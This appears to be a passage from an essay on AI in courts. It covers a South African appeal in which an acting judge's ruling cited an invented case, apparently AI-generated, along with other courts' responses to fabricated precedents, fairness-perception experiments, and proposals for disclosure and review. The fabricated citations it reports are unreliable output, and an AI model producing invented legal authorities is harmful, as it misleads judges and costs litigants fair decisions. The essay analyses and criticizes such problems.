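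The case was also a poor test of the issue. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, found no fact in the decision to support the claim that Parlade had used AI. In an earlier *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Nevada counted at least ten federal cases that Phillips had brought over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, none of which succeeded.

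### *FJL v TGO*

A South African case had much better evidence. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer temporarily serving on the bench, ruled that they should stay, and later ordered that the ruling take effect while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged that order before three judges of the High Court in Johannesburg.

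Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers listed eleven errors in the acting judge's citations. Some cases had the wrong reference, and some quotations combined passages from different judgments. One case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon," did not exist, although the judgment cited it in five paragraphs. Both sides accepted the list, and the mother's lawyer had not supplied any of the false references.

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a three-judge panel of the High Court of South Africa unanimously dismissed the appeal on July 31. Judge Wright, with Judge Mahosi agreeing, thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI, so the holding concerns the children's schooling. The father's lawyer had conceded that the errors did not make the order void.

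Judge Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She considered AI the most plausible explanation for the invented case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, since he had not yet had a chance to respond. She wrote that she would have found a breach of section 34 of the Constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court, if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine." Her statement does not bind other courts, because it was unnecessary to the result and only one of the three judges made it. But Webber Wentzel expects it to be persuasive, and believes it is the first statement by a South African judge that adjudication by machine would be unconstitutional.

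Her reasoning would also put some presumptively binding outputs at legal risk. South Africa's Constitutional Court has held that a court must apply its own reasoning to the material issues and reach a conclusion on them (Milo 2026, *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*). A judge who only checks whether an approved reason for override exists may never reach a conclusion on the issue. An output limited to one general question, like the Social Security grids, would be easier to defend because the judge would still have to reason through the other issues.

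### What to do with a ruling that may be a machine's

Courts have responded to invented authorities in different ways. Opperman quoted a July 2026 ruling in which India's Supreme Court set aside the decisions of a company law tribunal and its appeal body. The Supreme Court declared that a decision based on fake AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law," even if the fake material did not affect the outcome. It sent the case back for a new decision and added that it was not restricting the proper use of AI.

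Opperman instead ignored the acting judge's faulty citations, applied the real law to the facts herself and reached the same result. She also referred the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council, the body that disciplines South African lawyers. Her approach seems fairer to the parties. Under the Indian rule, the mother would have lost an order she was entitled to, in the middle of the school year, because of the judge's mistake. The Indian rule gives judges a stronger reason to check their sources, but disciplinary action can do that without punishing a litigant. A fresh decision on appeal works less well if the first judge used AI to decide which witness to believe. Appeal judges who never saw the witnesses cannot easily reassess their credibility, so the case needs a new hearing.

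South Africa's Labour Court dealt with a similar mistake in October 2026. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that a commissioner at the state's labor arbitration body had relied on a judgment that did not exist, apparently without checking what AI had given him. The court called his ruling a "nullity" because the employer's insolvency protection barred the proceedings, so the case, like *FJL v TGO*, is no precedent for the view that relying on AI makes a ruling void.

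It is difficult to prove that a judge delegated a decision unless the judgment contains an obvious mistake, such as an invented case. Webber Wentzel explains that South African judges' deliberations are confidential, judges do not disclose what their clerks contributed, and courts presume judges keep their oath unless strong evidence shows otherwise. A judge who adopted an error-free machine draft in full would leave almost no evidence of having done so. In this respect, an openly binding output is less dangerous than secret reliance on an advisory one, because the parties know the binding output exists and can challenge it. The father in *FJL v TGO* had to infer from wrong citations that software might have been involved.

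Rules differ on whether judges must disclose their use of AI. Guidance for judges in England and Wales does not generally require them to describe their preparatory work, including their use of AI, and under New Zealand's guidance they need not disclose using a chatbot. By contrast, guidelines that a Council of Europe commission issued in December 2025 give parties a right to know which parts of a decision generative AI assisted. South Africa's draft policy would reportedly require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI and name the tool. Mawson (2026), in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, found that the judiciary had still not finalized the policy in October 2026.

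A higher court would learn from disclosure that the judge used AI, but not whether the judge made the decision. Milo describes a useful test from a dispute over his own work. As a trainee in 1999, he wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award, and the losing party claimed that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to him. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to the help and the arbitrator had directed and revised the draft. The court held that the question was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment."

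A higher court could apply the same test to software if judges had to keep the machine's draft. Extensive changes would be good evidence of independent judgment. An unchanged draft would prove less, because the judge may have read it carefully and agreed with all of it. The court could then check whether the ruling deals with something the draft could not have covered, such as testimony given after the software produced it. If the ruling ignores important testimony of this kind, the judge probably did not decide the case.

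## The litigant's chance to be heard and to receive reasons

The tenant who sued for her $1,500 deposit may care more about whether anything she said could have changed the result than about who formally decided her case. The court's software recommended that the landlord return only $600, partly because it had the wrong move-out date. If the recommendation is presumptively binding, someone has to notice the date, realize that it matters and produce the receipt for her keys. A lawyer would probably check the date early. A tenant without a lawyer may spend the hearing arguing that the landlord's photographs exaggerate the damage, which is not an accepted reason for an override. She then loses $900, partly because of an error that her own paperwork could have proved.

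If the output is advisory, the judge can still agree with the tenant about the photographs. But the judge may instead read the recommendation, find it sensible and write that the landlord's evidence was more convincing. Unless someone tells her, the tenant will not learn that the software suggested $600 or used the wrong date, so she cannot respond to the recommendation and has no reason to bring the receipt.

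Landau and colleagues point out that people on low incomes already find it hard to contest government decisions. Many cannot afford a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and the procedures involve confusing paperwork and time away from work or family. Under a presumption, they must also find a flaw in a computer system's output and match it to a ground the law accepts. Carmen Campbell, the hotel maid in the Social Security case, had a similar problem when nobody told her that "light work" was the central issue.

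### Whether a hearing can change the result

In *Algorithms and the persuadable judge*, Karnow (2020), a retired judge, imagines a litigant choosing between two doors. One leads to a judge or jury with no known record of accuracy in this kind of case, and the other to an algorithm that gets 95 percent of cases right, although nobody knows how. Karnow suggests that people prefer the human because they think they can affect the result by showing how their case differs from others. He places this power near the heart of due process and concludes that "only humans can be persuaded."

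A litigant's choice between the algorithm and a human judge depends on the strength of her case. Suppose a party who deserves to win does so 95 percent of the time with the algorithm and 70 percent with the human, and a party who deserves to lose wins 5 percent of the time with the algorithm and 30 percent with the human. Part of the appeal of a persuadable judge is therefore the chance to win a case one ought to lose, which the law has no reason to protect. Karnow's argument is stronger for a litigant whose case the algorithm gets wrong, because if nothing she says can affect the output, its accuracy in other cases does not help her.

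Some software responds to argument, at least in the sense that its output changes. A language model given the parties' briefs may reach a different result if one brief cites a controlling precedent, whereas a defendant's testimony cannot change a risk score that depends only on past records. In the war crimes experiment by Posner and Saran, GPT-4o followed precedent while human judges responded mainly to sympathy. A strong precedent might therefore give a litigant more influence over the model than over a judge, who might respond more to a moving story.

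Legally, any argument that persuades the judge can change the result when the output is advisory, while a presumption excludes some arguments, such as a different view of how much weight the evidence deserves. In practice, a party cannot answer an output she has never seen, so the tenant with the receipt would be better off under a presumption with full disclosure than under hidden advice. A defendant who mainly needs the judge to weigh the evidence differently would be better off with advice. Advice that both sides see before the hearing would serve both the tenant and the defendant.

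### Reasons as a limit on automation

A losing party also needs reasons in order to appeal. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents an argument by Northon Salomão De Oliveira, of the Brazilian Bar Association, that the duty to give reasons limits how far courts can automate:

1. A court's authority to bind the parties depends on a justification that is specific to the case and open to review, and that a human judge has written and can defend.
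2. Statistical systems rely on correlations, so they cannot supply such a justification, however accurate they are overall.
3. Software may therefore support a judge's decision but may not replace it.

De Oliveira's proposed test is whether the human's reasoning remains the act that has legal effect. A comply-or-explain rule can pass if the judge also writes real reasons when following the output. A presumptively binding output has more difficulty passing, because the judge could write, "I have considered the tenant's objections, and none is a sufficient reason to depart." A higher court can review that statement, but it only explains why the output stands and gives no reason why the landlord should keep $900.

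The argument's first premise is too broad to describe all courts, because American juries bind the parties and usually give no reasons. The second premise is more convincing for a risk score than for a draft judgment that applies a stated rule to the facts. The reasons in such a draft, however, may not be what produced its conclusion.

Cox (2026), a law professor, argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that human reasons can have the same defect. Critics of AI judges often demand an "aligned" explanation, one that matches how the decision-maker actually reached the result. Cox argues that honest and unbiased human judges often fail to give one too, because of normative uncertainty, which means being unsure what one ought to do even when the facts are clear.

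Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a statute allows a landlord to evict a family. She considers a wrongful eviction five times as bad as wrongly letting the family stay. The expected harm is 2 units if she orders the eviction (0.4 × 5) and 0.6 if she refuses (0.6 × 1), so she rules for the family. Her opinion will probably defend the family's reading of the statute without mentioning that she thought that reading was less likely to be correct.

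Cox also criticizes the usual argument for machines, that people have a right only to a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Engineers usually have to fix a system's objective in advance. That assumes they know what a better decision is, or that they can simply pick an objective when they don't know. A fixed objective can stop the system from considering moral uncertainty and the stakes, both of which the judge considered in the eviction case.

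Cox's first argument weakens the case for preferring human explanations, but the losing party can still use reasons that do not fully match the judge's motives. The landlord can appeal against the judge's reading of the statute even if that reading was not the judge's whole motive. Reasons make a decision contestable as long as the decision is overturned when a necessary reason is shown to be wrong. The same could be true of reasons generated by software, so contestability alone does not require a human author.

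Her second argument counts against binding force. A fixed risk cutoff applies the same trade-off to a defendant who would lose his job and home in jail as to one who would lose neither. A judge with an advisory score can consider that difference if bail law allows it. Under a presumption, the judge can consider it only if it is an accepted reason for an override.

### Litigants who want the law to change

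Some litigants accept the facts and argue that the court should change the rule. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) warns that combining human judges with AI could make such changes rarer. She reasons that translating a rule into code makes it more permanent, and that the common law, which develops through judges' decisions, already changes slowly. Over time, the law could stagnate and courts could lose legitimacy.

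For example, the tenant might argue that courts should stop assuming carpets last ten years, because landlords now buy cheaper ones. A trial judge with an advisory output could accept the argument, and an appeal court could then decide whether to adopt it more widely. Under a presumption, the trial judge would have to reject it as a disagreement with policy, so the appeal court would have fewer new ideas to consider.

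Crootof wrote before modern language models and considered AI poorly suited to applying rules in context. Models have since become much better at this, but her warning still applies. A model that follows precedent more faithfully than human judges, as GPT-4o did, might also preserve outdated rules more faithfully. Engineers can update the model, but a presumption in favor of its output prevents some of the rulings that would prompt them to do so. A legislature could reduce the problem by letting parties challenge the software's rule directly in a higher court that the output does not bind.

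### "Having your day in robot court"

The main experimental evidence on how people see AI judges comes from surveys about invented cases, not from actual litigants. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two large experiments with American adults. In September 2020, 1,710 people, chosen to match the US population in age, gender, race and politics, each read one story about a 25-year-old named John Smith, who loses in every story. In one, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he awaits sentencing for manslaughter because a teller died of a heart attack when John robbed a bank.

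The researchers randomly varied three features of the procedure:

- **Decision-maker.** Either a human or an algorithm decided. The stories presented both as highly competent.
- **Hearing.** John either presented his case in person or had no hearing. With the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.
- **Interpretability.** The reasoning either followed a flowchart that anyone could check or was too complex to describe in simple terms.

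Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points and an interpretable decision by 0.305. The gap between the human and the algorithm did not differ significantly between stories, although one concerned $2,500 and another up to ten extra years in prison. Ratings varied more with the setting than with the decision-maker. When a human decided, participants rated the sentencing procedure about 1.4 points fairer than the refund arbitration.

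In March 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. The gap in rated fairness between the human and the algorithm was 0.578 points, about a tenth of the scale's range. A hearing added 0.287 points and interpretability added 0.295, so people rated an algorithm with both features about as fair as a human with neither. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting."

Offsetting does not close the gap when both kinds of judge offer the same procedure. The average ratings below follow from the second experiment's regression results.

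| Procedure | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Hearing | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Not interpretable | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Interpretable | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |

The small increases in the gap could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that either feature narrowed it. An AI procedure can therefore offset the gap only if it gives litigants something the human procedure lacks. This might work for bail decisions that judges now make from paperwork in a few minutes, but not where people already get a proper hearing and a clear explanation.

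Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap different beliefs explained. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy explained 29.3 percent, and doubts about its thoroughness explained 27.3 percent. Doubts that it understood John's perspective explained 12 percent, and the belief that John would feel he had less chance to voice his arguments explained only 2 percent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that they could not test.

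The last figure does not test Karnow's claim, although it seems to count against it. His claim concerns whether speaking could change the outcome, and the question asked only whether John felt that he had a good opportunity to speak. Ratings also measure perceptions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a government could raise the ratings with pointless hearings or false explanations. *AI and justice* (2026), a Nuffield Foundation review of research, found that evaluations of AI in the justice system have concentrated on efficiency and task performance, and seldom measure fairness, understanding or the experience of the people affected.

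### Later experiments and the untested presumption

Researchers have since found the same gap in other settings. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 Germans official letters about moving a refugee, daycare places and university admission. Some letters were signed by an official, while others stated that the decision was fully automated. The gap was more than 0.47 points when a letter gave no reasons, cited only "applicable regulations" or stated a general rule. It fell to 0.17 when the letter explained what had caused the refusal, for example that the daycare centers a mother had chosen were full, and to 0.21 when it explained what would have changed the result, such as considering centers farther away.

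Specific reasons therefore narrowed the gap in ratings between human and automated decisions, whereas a hearing did not in the American experiments. But even the empty reference to "applicable regulations" raised ratings by about 0.4 points for human decisions and 0.3 for automated ones, compared with no reasons. People may find boilerplate reassuring even though it gives them nothing to contest.

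Other studies examine decisions that involve both a human and an algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. The sample came from an online marketplace and was 63 percent male, so it did not represent the country.

| Who decides | Average fairness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
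| A human who sees the algorithm's prediction and always does a separate analysis | 5.20 |
| A human alone | 4.89 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm and sometimes does a separate analysis | 4.84 |
| An algorithm that no human can override | 4.64 |

The difference between the human alone and the human who usually relied on the algorithm was not statistically significant. In a smaller experiment with 264 people, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that participants viewed joint human and AI decisions about as favorably as human ones.

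The largest follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some participants read about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. According to NJB's seminar notice, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the researchers varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief. Even minimal review eliminated the fairness gap overall. It also eliminated the gap among White and conservative participants, but only narrowed it among Black liberals.

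The researchers warn of "human-washing," in which token human review makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) similarly criticizes human oversight policies, which governments have made central to regulating these systems. A court that wanted public approval with the least effort could wrongly conclude from the 2026 experiments that a brief review is enough, because it satisfied people about as well as a careful one.

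None of these experiments tested a presumption, because the human either kept discretion or played no part in the decision. No participant read about a judge who believes John should go free but must detain him because the judge's reason for releasing him is not on an approved list.

Researchers could add that case to the bail story. One group would read that John persuades the judge, who is free to depart from the recommendation but finds other grounds for detaining him. Another would read that John persuades the judge, but the judge has no legal power to act on his argument. If the second group gave lower ratings, that would suggest that people value a judge's power to change the result, as Karnow believes. If both groups gave the same ratings, human-washing would be a greater danger, because even a powerless judge would reassure people. The researchers would also need versions in which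 John fails to persuade the judge, to separate the effect of the judge's power from the effect of the judge's opinion of the case.

### Disclosure, reasons, fresh decisions and appeals

Showing both parties the output before the hearing is probably the most useful change, because it helps under either design. The notice should include the inputs and, if the output is presumptively binding, the accepted reasons for overriding it. Landau and colleagues recommend that a notice tell people what they must present to contest a decision. The tenant's notice could read, "The software assumed that you moved out on May 1. If this is wrong, bring proof." Confirming each input at the hearing would also help, since the tenant might not realize that the date matters.

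*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that the process behind an output used in a judicial decision must be transparent and open to challenge. It also warns that parties who understand AI may gain an unfair advantage over those who do not. A landlord with fifty apartments will see many outputs and learn which evidence affects them, while a tenant may see only one. Courts could reduce this advantage by publishing anonymized outputs. Disclosure may help some people manipulate the system, but that risk is minor when the inputs are past facts that documents can prove.

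Judges should also have to give reasons when they follow an output. New Jersey does not require this when judges follow recommended release conditions. A two-sided duty would require the judge to answer the losing party's main objection and say what part the output played. A short answer would often be enough, such as "The receipt is for a different apartment." A higher court would still need to check that the answer fits the case, since the German experiment suggests that people may accept empty reasons.

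When the software's output is advisory, even an honest judge may not know how much it influenced the ruling. In a sample of cases, a court could have judges write a provisional decision before seeing the output and a final one afterward. Comparing the two would show how often the output changed the result, which litigants and appeal courts cannot otherwise see.

A right to a fresh human decision would help people who cannot identify a flaw in the algorithm's output, because they would not need to give a reason for requesting one. The value of this right depends heavily on who uses it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* suggests that AI could handle repetitive small claims, and treats an appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard.

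Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 200 wrong. If 30 percent of the people who wrongly lost and 10 percent of those who rightly lost ask for a judge, there will be 140 new hearings. Judges who decide 85 percent of these cases correctly will fix 51 errors and create 12, leaving 161 errors. If 90 percent of the people who wrongly lost asked for a judge, there would be 260 hearings and 59 errors would remain. Clear notices and a simple way to ask could therefore matter more than a small improvement in the judges' accuracy.

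The new judge should hear the party and reach a provisional view before seeing the software's answer, or the decision may not be very independent of it. Fees would discourage weak requests for a hearing, but also strong ones from poor people. A court could instead let people request a hearing by ticking a box on the notice, and limit the system to claims for which the court has enough judges to hear everyone who asks.

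Karnow wrote that it is unclear what appellate review of an algorithm's decision would involve. Under a presumption, a higher court could at least review the judge's refusal to override the output despite an error that the court can check. Such review depends on the other repairs, because the party needs disclosure to find the error and the higher court needs reasons to see how the judge dealt with it.

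Few people will appeal over $900, but one successful appeal could correct the same error for everyone. Landau and colleagues also recommend that agencies monitor how many people challenge a system's decisions and why, because a high rate may indicate a flaw. A low rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the outputs are usually right or that the people who lose cannot tell when the outputs are wrong.
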